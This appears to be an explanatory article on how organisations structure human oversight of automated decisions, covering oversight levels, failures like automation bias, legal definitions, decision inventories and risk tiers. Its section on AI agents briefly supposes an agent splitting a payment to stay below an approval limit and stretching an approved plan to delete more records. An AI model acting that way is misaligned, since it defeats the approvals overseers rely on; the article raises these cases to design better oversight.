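# Human oversight of automated decisions: ranking risk, reviewing cases, escalating and halting

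## What human oversight is and why it needs a procedure

Human oversight of automated decisions is the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce harm. Public agencies use software to decide benefit claims, banks to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and hospitals to flag suspicious scans. Companies also let AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, move money and change records. In most of these settings, somebody has the job of catching the software's mistakes, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require such oversight for high-risk systems. How many mistakes that person catches depends on how the organisation sets up the work.

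An automated decision is an outcome for a person or organisation that software produces or largely determines, using fixed rules or a model trained on data. Official definitions differ slightly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even one that only gives an officer a score or a summary. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

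The harder cases are systems that make a recommendation but leave the formal decision to a person. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of Durham Constabulary, a British police force. Officers there had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the risk category an algorithm had assigned. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as fully automated when staff rely on it this heavily.

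Suppose a benefits agency runs a system that decides 10,000 claims a week. A reviewer is a person who checks individual decisions and can change them. In prior review, the reviewer checks a claim before the decision takes effect. A sampled audit is a review of a selection of the decisions that took effect without prior review.

### Approving, watching and checking totals

Writers on oversight usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop" in which the system takes in data and acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and over the loop if they set objectives and review aggregate performance. At the benefits agency, an official who approves every refusal is in the loop. A team that watches the day's claims on a screen and pulls out the unusual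 ones is on the loop. A manager who reads monthly figures on refusals and appeals is over the loop.

Approval can stop a wrong refusal before the claimant loses any money, but staff must review every claim, including those the system got right. Monthly figures take little work to check and can reveal a pattern that no single file would show, such as a jump in refusals in one district, but only after the refusals have gone out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends combining the arrangements, with individual approval for claims above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

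The labels vary between frameworks. In *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, the on-the-loop supervisor oversees aggregate behaviour, which is roughly what the other scheme calls over the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add "human-in-command", where people keep primary authority and the software only supports them. It is safer to specify what the person sees, when they see it and what they can change than to rely on a label.

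### A definition with three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity whose goal is to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation names people for the role and trains them. The work is often split among several people or organisations, who monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so an agency can't show that its oversight is effective just by having reviewers open every file.

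They divide the work into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with the system across many cases. A developer notices that accuracy is drifting and retrains the model, or a manager changes the task or the staffing.
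- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order a retraining.

People in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also pass problems to one another. A reviewer at the benefits agency who corrects the same misread payslip format every day helps those claimants, but the cause remains unless someone who can change the system learns of the corrections. The layers are roles, so one person can hold several.

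Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of what an organisation may expect from its overseers. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection comes next and requires the person to spot an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which people intervene when outputs are wrong and leave the right ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together outperform either one alone.

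### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight effectively reduces risk if and only if the person meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if everyone in the workplace ignores the overseer's objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action against it, which does not require perfect knowledge. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lose self-control because the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due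 regard to everyone the system affects.

The EDPS restates the conditions in plainer words and replaces self-control with "agency". Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with inattention, lack of sleep and intoxication, whereas the EDPS is mostly concerned with staff who fear the consequences of overriding a system or feel unqualified to contradict it. An organisation probably has to deal with both kinds of problem separately, since shorter shifts help with inattention but not with fear of a manager.

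Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. They equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer for missing an error if it never gave that reviewer the time or the information to find it. Their argument is conceptual, without measurement, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting.

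### Why appointing a person is not enough

The best-known objection to relying on a human monitor comes from Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* discusses operators of industrial plants, with examples from flight decks, and concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria than a person can, so the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

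Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform more like a beginner when taking over.

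Bainbridge's argument does not fully apply to benefit claims. The operator Bainbridge describes watches a process in motion, while a reviewer has a file and usually more than a few seconds. The reviewer may also know a fact that the system never received, such as a letter explaining a gap in someone's earnings. Reviewers can do the task when they have information or a standard of judgement that the software lacks, but the argument still holds if they look at the same data with less skill and less time.

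Even a fairly good reviewer may not reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer who checks them all corrects 10 of those errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns more than 10 of the 980 correct decisions, the total number of errors rises. Wrongly overturning about 1% of correct decisions is enough to cancel the benefit, though a simple count doesn't reflect that some errors do more harm than others.

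More often, the worry is that people will accept a system's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Experimenters have measured it among radiologists, for instance. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to attend to other things. If nothing bad happens for a long time, this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness.

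Poland's job centres show how the workplace can produce the same result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jedrzej Niklas, describes a scoring system that used 24 data points to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could apply for. Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 case in 100.

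That figure would be fine for a system that was right 99% of the time, but in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Niklas attributes the low rate mainly to a lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, also links the clerks' capacity for oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on cognitive limits.

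Oversight of Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because of the staff's intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. By the EDPS's account, staff could in theory override the output and understood enough to do so, but performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. *LAAF* calls this kind of formal sign-off, with no real examination of the evidence, ceremonial review.

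### Four published procedures

Human oversight needs a written procedure because a job description covers very little of what it involves. Four published procedures are worth comparing, and they have different starting points.

Gaube and colleagues supply a template in which an organisation describes the task, the system, the people and the setting, then fills in who monitors what in each layer and how they intervene. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists features that good oversight could have, so that EU institutions can check how mature their arrangements are. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate each use of AI by the system's influence on the decision and by the consequence of an error, and use the two ratings to decide how closely people should be involved.

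The fourth comes from a practitioner, Nakrani, whose book chapter *The LOOP-SAFE Framework* sets out eight steps and calls for a document for each before launch. The team locates the decision (an inventory), orders cases by risk (tiers, each with its own level of review), and decides what evidence a reviewer must see (an evidence packet). It estimates the staff time and delay that review will add (a capacity model), samples decisions after the fact (a sampling policy), and aligns reviewers on one standard (a rubric). It then feeds reviewers' findings back into the system (a feedback schema) and plans how to escalate cases and exit when the review loop cannot cope (an escalation plan). For the first step, Nakrani advises reviewing at the earliest point where the system can still prevent harm. For example, the software may have retrieved the wrong policy well before a person reads its polished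 reply to a customer.

| Step | Gaube and colleagues | EDPS checklist | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Nakrani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the decisions | One chosen task at a time | Absent | One chosen use at a time | Decision inventory |
| Rank by risk | Lists risks, no ranking | No method | Influence and consequence matrix | Four tiers |
| Choose cases for a person | No rule | Extra reviewer for high stakes | Set by use, not by case | Set by tier |
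| Present the evidence | Signals and interfaces | Confidence scores, plain-language reasons | Absent | Evidence packet |
| Limit workload | Notes resource limits | Quota per shift | Absent | Capacity model |
| Sample the rest | No plan | Fixed share of logs, such as 10% | Absent | Several kinds of sample |
| Train and test reviewers | Records competences | Known failures, injected anomalies | General call for training | Rubric, calibration sessions |
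| Escalate | Reports between layers | Documented route and tie-break | Absent | Escalation plan |
| Halt | Authority to halt | Authority to stop the line | Mentioned in one scenario | Criteria for pausing |

All four sources tie the amount of oversight to risk, but only two, Kandikatla and Radeljić's and Nakrani's, give a way to rank it. Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix still leaves room for argument. They write at one point that credit approval typically needs a person in the loop, but their worked loan scenario puts a human in command. The EDPS checklist is strongest on reviewers, with workload quotas, tests without the system's help and protection from reprisal for anyone who stops the system, but it doesn't cover how to find the decisions that need oversight. None of the four sets conditions for restarting a halted system.

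*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, contains much the same parts: limits on each reviewer's load, triage by risk, planted errors to test reviewers, and authority to stop or roll back an agent's actions. This agreement is weak evidence that the measures work, because people who read the same literature can arrive at the same untested advice.

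These procedures have had little testing. Sub-teams of Gaube's co-authors filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, but nobody measured whether harm fell. Kandikatla and Radeljić worked through three illustrative scenarios. Nakrani gives a worked example about customer support but no trial data. The EDPS presents its checklist as an aid to self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, and reports no trial of it. The case for following any of these procedures therefore rests on the evidence for their separate parts, which is stronger for some parts than for others.

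### The order of work

Nakrani's order is a sensible base, with the EDPS's material on reviewers added and halting treated as a step of its own. For the invented benefits agency it runs as follows:

1. Find every point at which software produces or largely determines an outcome, including the steps that come before the final decision on a claim.
2. Rank those kinds of decision by the harm an error could do.
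3. Choose which of the 10,000 weekly claims a person sees before they take effect, within the hours that staff have. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes the point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and not only on how competent those reviewers are.
4. Present each of those claims so that the reviewer can judge it.
5. Sample the claims that nobody reviewed.
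6. Train the reviewers, and test them on cases with known answers.
7. Give them a route for escalation, which means passing a case or a concern to someone with more authority or expertise.
8. Decide in advance who can halt the system, on what signs, and what must be true before it restarts.
9. Measure whether all this reduces harm, and keep the records that would let an outsider check.

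## Finding the decisions that need oversight

A decision inventory is a list of every point in a workflow where software produces or largely determines an outcome for someone. The software lists that many organisations already keep are a poor substitute, because a program can make several decisions, and programs from several suppliers can contribute to the same decision. It is easier to start from an outcome, such as a refusal, a smaller payment or a long delay, and work backwards through the steps that led to it.

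The invented benefits agency puts its 10,000 weekly claims through four steps. First, software reads the documents a claimant uploads, such as payslips and rent agreements, and turns them into figures. Second, it checks the declared income against tax records. Third, it retrieves the policy document that applies and calculates whether the claimant qualifies and for how much. Finally, it writes and sends a letter. Misreading a payslip in the first step can lead to a wrongful refusal even if the calculation is flawless, although most managers would probably say the agency makes its decision in the third step.

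Small error rates also add up along a chain like this. If each of four steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 4% of cases (1 − 0.99⁴) will contain at least one error, though some of those errors won't change the result.

For each step, the inventory should record:

- What the step decides, as a question with possible answers. "Which figure on this payslip is the weekly pay?" is usable, while "document processing" is too vague to check.
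- What makes the decision: a fixed rule, a learned model, a person or some mixture, with the version and the supplier.
- Which data it uses, including anything it takes over from an earlier step.
- What happens to the claimant if the answer is wrong.
- Who can change the answer. This should be someone with the actual permission in the software, not just a person whose job description mentions oversight.
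- Until when a change still prevents the harm. This is often well before the formal deadline for an appeal.

Official process diagrams tend to leave out steps that nobody thinks of as decisions. A more reliable method is to trace a few dozen finished claims, including refusals, through the logs and note every field that software wrote or changed. The team can then alter one of those fields and rerun the case. If the outcome changes, the step that filled in the field belongs in the inventory. This doesn't work where a person makes the final decision, because the team can't rerun that person's judgment. In those cases, the team has to find out how much the software's output influences the people who see it, a problem that courts and regulators have also been arguing about.

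### Scores and recommendations

Durham's custody officers often followed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), an algorithm that placed each arrested person in a low, moderate or high category for the risk of reoffending within two years. The moderate category made a person eligible for a rehabilitation programme. An inventory that listed only the officer's decision would omit HART's categorisation, which largely determined who got the programme.

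In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a commercial version of this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit-information company that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

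The court disagreed. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that calculating the score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had officially decided nothing, or from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

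The same score can therefore be a decision at one lender and a minor input at another. The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so an organisation that buys scores should list each one in its inventory and record how often the outcome follows the score.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed a very broad definition of "decision" in 2026. *Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Wiggin, gives the definition as a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis that "may either impact or influence actions taken" or engage a person's right. On a natural reading, this would include the benefits agency's finding that a claimant's income doesn't match the tax records, since the finding influences the calculation.

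The UK's special rules on automated decisions apply to far fewer cases than the broad meaning of "automated decision" covers. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) limits them to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without meaningful human involvement. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The broad meaning is more useful for an inventory, because a team can only judge whether a decision is significant after writing it down.

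### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has gone further and put the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the software. Its law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers hiring, lending, housing, public benefits and other fields. It applies where an output "materially influences" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out the statutory test, which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

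Colorado's rules cover more than California's, which also start on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California regulates only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado regulates technology whose output is used to "make, guide or assist" a decision and materially influences the result. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to tighten its threshold because it is broader than California's.

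Outsiders cannot easily prove that a score influenced a decision, so the Colorado Attorney General adopted a presumption of influence on 19 November 2026. Under Rule 6.2, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes material influence if the technology produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed that output "before or during the decision-making process." In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding.

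But the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. According to Staney, the evidence can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision inconsistent with the score also helps. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

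Business groups object that a decision-maker can see a score without being influenced by it. Crenshaw (2026) made this argument for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which opposed a presumption in the October draft. The draft presumed influence where the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. This would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion, so Crenshaw argued that the draft confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy. The presumption would also weaken the incentive to have people review outputs. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, on the August draft, the Chamber had already asked for a test of whether the output was a substantial factor.

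Arithmetic supports the objection, at least for agreement. Suppose a system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer who never sees its output is right in 90%. If their errors are independent, they will agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases, even though the system has no influence on the reviewer. Errors tend to fall on the same hard cases, which raises agreement further. Agreement of 99% is more suspicious, since two equally accurate and independent judges would each have to be right about 99.5% of the time to reach it.

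But the presumption can be rebutted, and the organisation is much better placed than a rejected applicant to show how it decided. It can have reviewers record their own judgement on a random set of cases, then reveal the score and count how often they change their minds. One of the two options in the August draft listed as rebuttal evidence a judgement recorded before the output was available. The count may somewhat understate the score's influence, because reviewers may be reluctant to drop an answer they have just recorded, but it measures that influence much more directly than an agreement rate does.

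If disagreement with the software counts as evidence of independent review, an employer could cite a handful of overruled scores as proof, although they are weak evidence about the hundreds of cases in which the recruiter accepted the software's score. Counting disagreements could even encourage reviewers to overturn a few correct decisions just to have disagreements on record.

The presumption settles only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. In early December 2026, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

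Legal coverage is a poor guide to what belongs in an inventory. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, also wanted the rules to say that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. But a summary can omit the letter that explains a gap in someone's earnings, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not know the letter exists. Selecting cases for review also determines which cases go unreviewed. The inventory should therefore include these tools even where the law does not cover them.

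### Screening, terms and default settings

Some of the most harmful decisions never reach a person. *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that answers enquiries for a New Zealand law firm. A caller lost their job 80 days ago, and employees there usually have 90 days to raise a grievance. The assistant applies the firm's criteria and classes the caller as "not a fit", and no lawyer hears about it. The deadline passes ten days later. The assistant made the most important legal decision in the exchange for this caller, even though the firm may regard it as administrative help.

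Nobody could have caught this by checking what reached the lawyers. Strydom makes the same point about hiring, where a manager who signs off a shortlist doesn't see who was left off it. So the inventory needs an entry for every point at which a case can drop out, even without a formal refusal. It should also record what sends a case to a person. If the assistant passes on only the enquiries it classifies as outside its role, it controls when its own supervision starts. Strydom recommends triggers that the tool does not control, such as any mention of a dismissal or a deadline.

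Decisions about the terms of an acceptance can also be easy to miss. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of a tenant who has to pay two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because a system profiled the tenant as likely to damage the property. The tenant gets the flat, so a list of refusals would not include the case. At the benefits agency, the equivalent is a claim that the system approves for too little money.

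Default settings are perhaps the easiest decisions to overlook, because someone made them once, often years ago, and the software has applied them ever since. When Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked detailed earnings records, its default was to take a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits for the other half. The annual total is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation then shows $13,000 of undeclared income during the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the person earned nothing in that period and no caseworker had judged otherwise.

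A team can find defaults by asking what the software does when a document is missing, two records conflict, a claimant doesn't reply or a program times out. The team can also list every cut-off score and who chose it, because moving a cut-off from 70 to 75 can change more outcomes than a reviewer changes in a year.

### Reviewing at the earliest useful step

Once the team has written down the steps, it can decide where a check would help most. Nakrani's rule is to review at the earliest point where harm is still preventable, and the example of a wrongly retrieved policy shows why.

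Suppose the invented agency used to require 24 months of residence and lowered this to 12 months on 1 April. Someone who has lived in the country for 18 months claims on 3 April, but the software retrieves the old policy document, applies the old rule correctly and refuses the claim. The letter gives the claimant's name and length of residence accurately, cites the policy and politely explains that 18 months is less than 24. A reviewer who compares the letter with the file will find nothing wrong. The reviewer could notice the error only by checking which policy was in force on 3 April, and is unlikely to think of doing so when the letter is well written.

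A check at the retrieval step also takes much less work. The same wrong document affects every claim of that type, so reviewers at the end of the process would have to spot the same mistake repeatedly. At the retrieval step, one policy officer can confirm once that the software uses the new document for claims from 1 April onwards. A fixed rule that compares the claim's date with the dates on the document could do most of this without a person.

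Taken literally, though, the rule would require people to check every payslip reading, and many of the errors they found would not affect the claimant's entitlement. Someone who checks the first step also can't see a mistake that arises in the third. It makes more sense to apply the rule separately to each kind of error. Review can help from when a reviewer could first recognise the error until the harm is no longer preventable, and the check should come as early in that period as possible. Some errors only become recognisable late, for instance when each figure looks plausible but together they describe a household that pays more rent than it earns, so the agency still needs to check some finished decisions.

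### The agency's inventory

The invented agency's software reads and matches documents during the day, calculates entitlement overnight and sends letters the next morning. Payments go out on Fridays. Its inventory looks like this:

| Step | What it decides | By what | On which data | Effect of an error | Who can change it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reading | Is the document legible, and what is the claimant's pay? | Learned model | Uploaded payslips and rent agreements | Wrong income in every later step | Intake clerk | Start of the overnight calculation |
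| Missing-document default | Does the claim close if no document arrives? | Fixed setting | Upload records | Refusal without any look at the claim | Operations manager (setting), claims officer (single claim) | Closing date of the claim |
| Income matching | Does this tax record belong to the claimant and agree with the declared income? | Learned model for names, fixed rule for amounts | Declared income, payslip figures, tax records | Another person's earnings reduce or stop the payment | Income officer | Start of the overnight calculation |
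| Entitlement calculation: policy retrieval | Which policy document applies? | Search software | Claim type, claim date, policy library | Wrong rule for every claim of that type | Policy officer | Start of the overnight calculation |
| Entitlement calculation: result | Does the claimant qualify, and for how much? | Fixed rules | All figures above, policy document | Wrongful refusal, underpayment or overpayment | Claims officer | Dispatch of the letter (refusals), Friday's payment run (amounts) |
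| Letter | Which reasons and which appeal deadline does the claimant read? | Language model | Result, policy document | Claimant misses the deadline or sends the wrong evidence | Claims officer | Dispatch the next morning |

The four steps have become six entries, and the last column shows a problem the agency might otherwise have missed. A claims officer can correct a refusal only between the end of the overnight calculation and the dispatch of the letter. If the letters leave at eight and officers start work at nine, no officer can make a correction in time. The agency would have to hold refusals for about a day, or accept that officers can correct them only after the letters have gone out.

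The letter has its own entry because it can do harm even when the result is correct. If it gives the wrong appeal deadline, a claimant may lose the right to challenge the decision, much like the caller to the law firm.

An inventory goes out of date whenever somebody changes a model, a cut-off, a supplier or a policy document. The simplest safeguard is to require an update to the relevant entry before the change is released.

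### Actions by AI agents

The four-step list works because every claim takes the same route. An AI agent chooses its own route and may search, read, draft and discard dozens of times before it finishes a task. Listing each of these steps as a decision would produce an unusable inventory that differed for every task. For agents, it is more practical to list the actions that change something outside the agent's own working notes, such as a payment, a deletion, an email or a change to someone's access rights.

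Suppose the agency has an agent clean up duplicate claimant records. The agent may compare thousands of pairs of records without affecting anyone, but once it deletes a record, a claimant may lose a payment. The inventory entry is therefore "delete a claimant record", with the same six fields as before. The last field might be the date the agency overwrites its backups, because staff can restore the record until then. The agent's earlier searches and comparisons are still worth logging as evidence for whoever reviews the deletion.

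A team can find these actions by going through the agent's permissions rather than its instructions. If the agent has a tool for issuing refunds, refunds go in the inventory even if nobody intends the agent to issue any. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer, a list of its tools reveals very little, so the team can instead list the databases, accounts and files the agent can alter.

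Looking up information is usually harmless, but it can disclose data. If an agent pastes a claimant's medical details into an outside search engine, nobody can undo the disclosure. Any action that sends data out of the organisation therefore belongs on the list of actions that need oversight.

Each inventory entry should also cover the total over a day or a task, as well as the single action. Deleting one record may be minor and deleting 5,000 a disaster, and an agent could split one large payment into many small ones that each stay below an approval limit. A person who approves an agent's plan has not necessarily approved every action that follows. If the plan is to "remove duplicates" and the agent later starts counting more records as duplicates, the approval no longer matches the deletions. The reviewer needs to see the action itself before it takes effect, including the actual records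 or the amount and recipient.

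## Ranking kinds of decision by risk

A team can't give every entry in its inventory the same attention, so it sorts the entries into risk tiers, which are classes of decisions that get the same level of review because their possible harm is similar. The team ranks kinds of decision, such as "terminate a benefit", before any individual case arrives. Managers can then plan staffing, and lawyers or claimants' representatives can challenge the ranking before anyone's payment depends on it. Ranking in advance also makes it harder for a manager with a backlog to reclassify that week's terminations as low-risk.

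### Six criteria

Severity is how much an error harms the person affected. It depends on that person's circumstances, since a $50 loss that only annoys one person can make another miss a rent payment. The number of people affected should include everyone a single fault could reach before somebody notices it. If a wrong setting takes $6 a week from each of 8,000 claimants, they lose $48,000 a week in total, although few would call their own loss serious.

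Reversibility depends more on whether the effects on the person's life can be undone than on whether the organisation can correct its records. An agency that repays three months of missed benefits can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. People's ability to contest a decision depends on whether they learn of it, understand the reasons and can appeal before the deadline. Vulnerability affects several of these criteria. A seriously ill claimant loses more from a wrongful refusal and is probably less likely to appeal, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that a kind of decision is safe.

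The last criterion is how far the software's output determines the outcome. If an officer weighs a score against other evidence, fewer of the system's errors reach the claimant. Organisations can easily overestimate how often officers do this (clerks in Poland's job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles), so the team should measure it before using it to justify a lower tier.

Nakrani adds novelty and policy sensitivity, and applies four tiers to an assistant that answers customers:

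| Tier | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Password-reset instructions | Send, then sample |
| Yellow | Refund under $50 | Send if confidence and rule checks pass, sample heavily |
| Orange | Refund above $500 | A person approves first |
| Red | Legal threat, medical question | Block and escalate |

A decision's risk tier depends mostly on what happens if the model's answer is wrong, and the model's confidence does not set it. Confidence is about how likely the answer is to be right. Nakrani points out that a model can be confident about a high-risk action that is wrong, while a low-confidence draft of an internal summary may be harmless. Software that has retrieved an outdated policy may also be equally confident about every claim it gets wrong as a result. A confidence score can still help pick out individual cases within a tier.

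### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government turns criteria like these into a score. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems, once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk:

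| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover topics such as rights, health, economic interests, reversibility and duration. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about mitigation, such as consultations, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) deducts 15% from its raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

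The levels matter because of the rules attached to them. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, ties them to human involvement as follows:

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | Same as Level I |
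| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Specific points for human intervention, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, kept the division between Levels II and III. It added that at Levels I and II people carry out quality assurance and can override the system, and that at Levels III and IV people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness.

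Suppose a department's system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to Level II, where no person needs to be directly involved. With 61, it would stay at Level III. A single point for, say, a privacy measure can therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision, even though the measure does nothing for someone whose claim the system wrongly refuses.

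Adding up points also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. The data questions carry slightly more weight than the impact questions, and the worst possible answers on both impact and decision give 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which is only Level II. A real system with such grave effects would probably score many more points, for example by using sensitive personal data, but the scoring does not guarantee it.

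The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows less about its system can therefore get a lower risk score. Counting an unknown answer as the highest-scoring option until somebody finds out would be safer.

### A list of uses, and a matrix

The EU's AI Act ranks risk by listing uses. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is a certain type of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

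The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is predictable, and providers cannot avoid it by giving optimistic answers to a 65-question assessment. They still have some room for self-assessment, because the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes that judgement first, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) discuss whether a person's involvement should change the classification as a general issue that applies to every listed use.

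The main drawback of a list is that it is coarse. A benefits system's decision to lower a payment by $6 falls under the same entry as its decision to terminate one. The European Commission can add uses to the list, and the Act requires it to consider the severity of harm, how many people are affected, their vulnerability and how easily the outcome can be reversed. A team would use nearly the same criteria, but the Commission applies them to a whole field of use.

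Kandikatla and Radeljić rank each use of AI in its context. They adapted their matrix from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. It gives equal weight to the model's influence and the consequence of an error:

| Resulting risk | Ratings for influence and consequence |
|---|---|
| High | Both high |
| Medium-high | One high, the other medium |
| Medium | Both medium, or one high and the other low |
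| Low-medium | One medium, the other low |
| Low | Both low |

High risk calls for a human in command, medium-high risk for a person who approves each output, and low risk for monitoring. The text is ambiguous about medium risk, which it includes in the ranges for both approval and monitoring.

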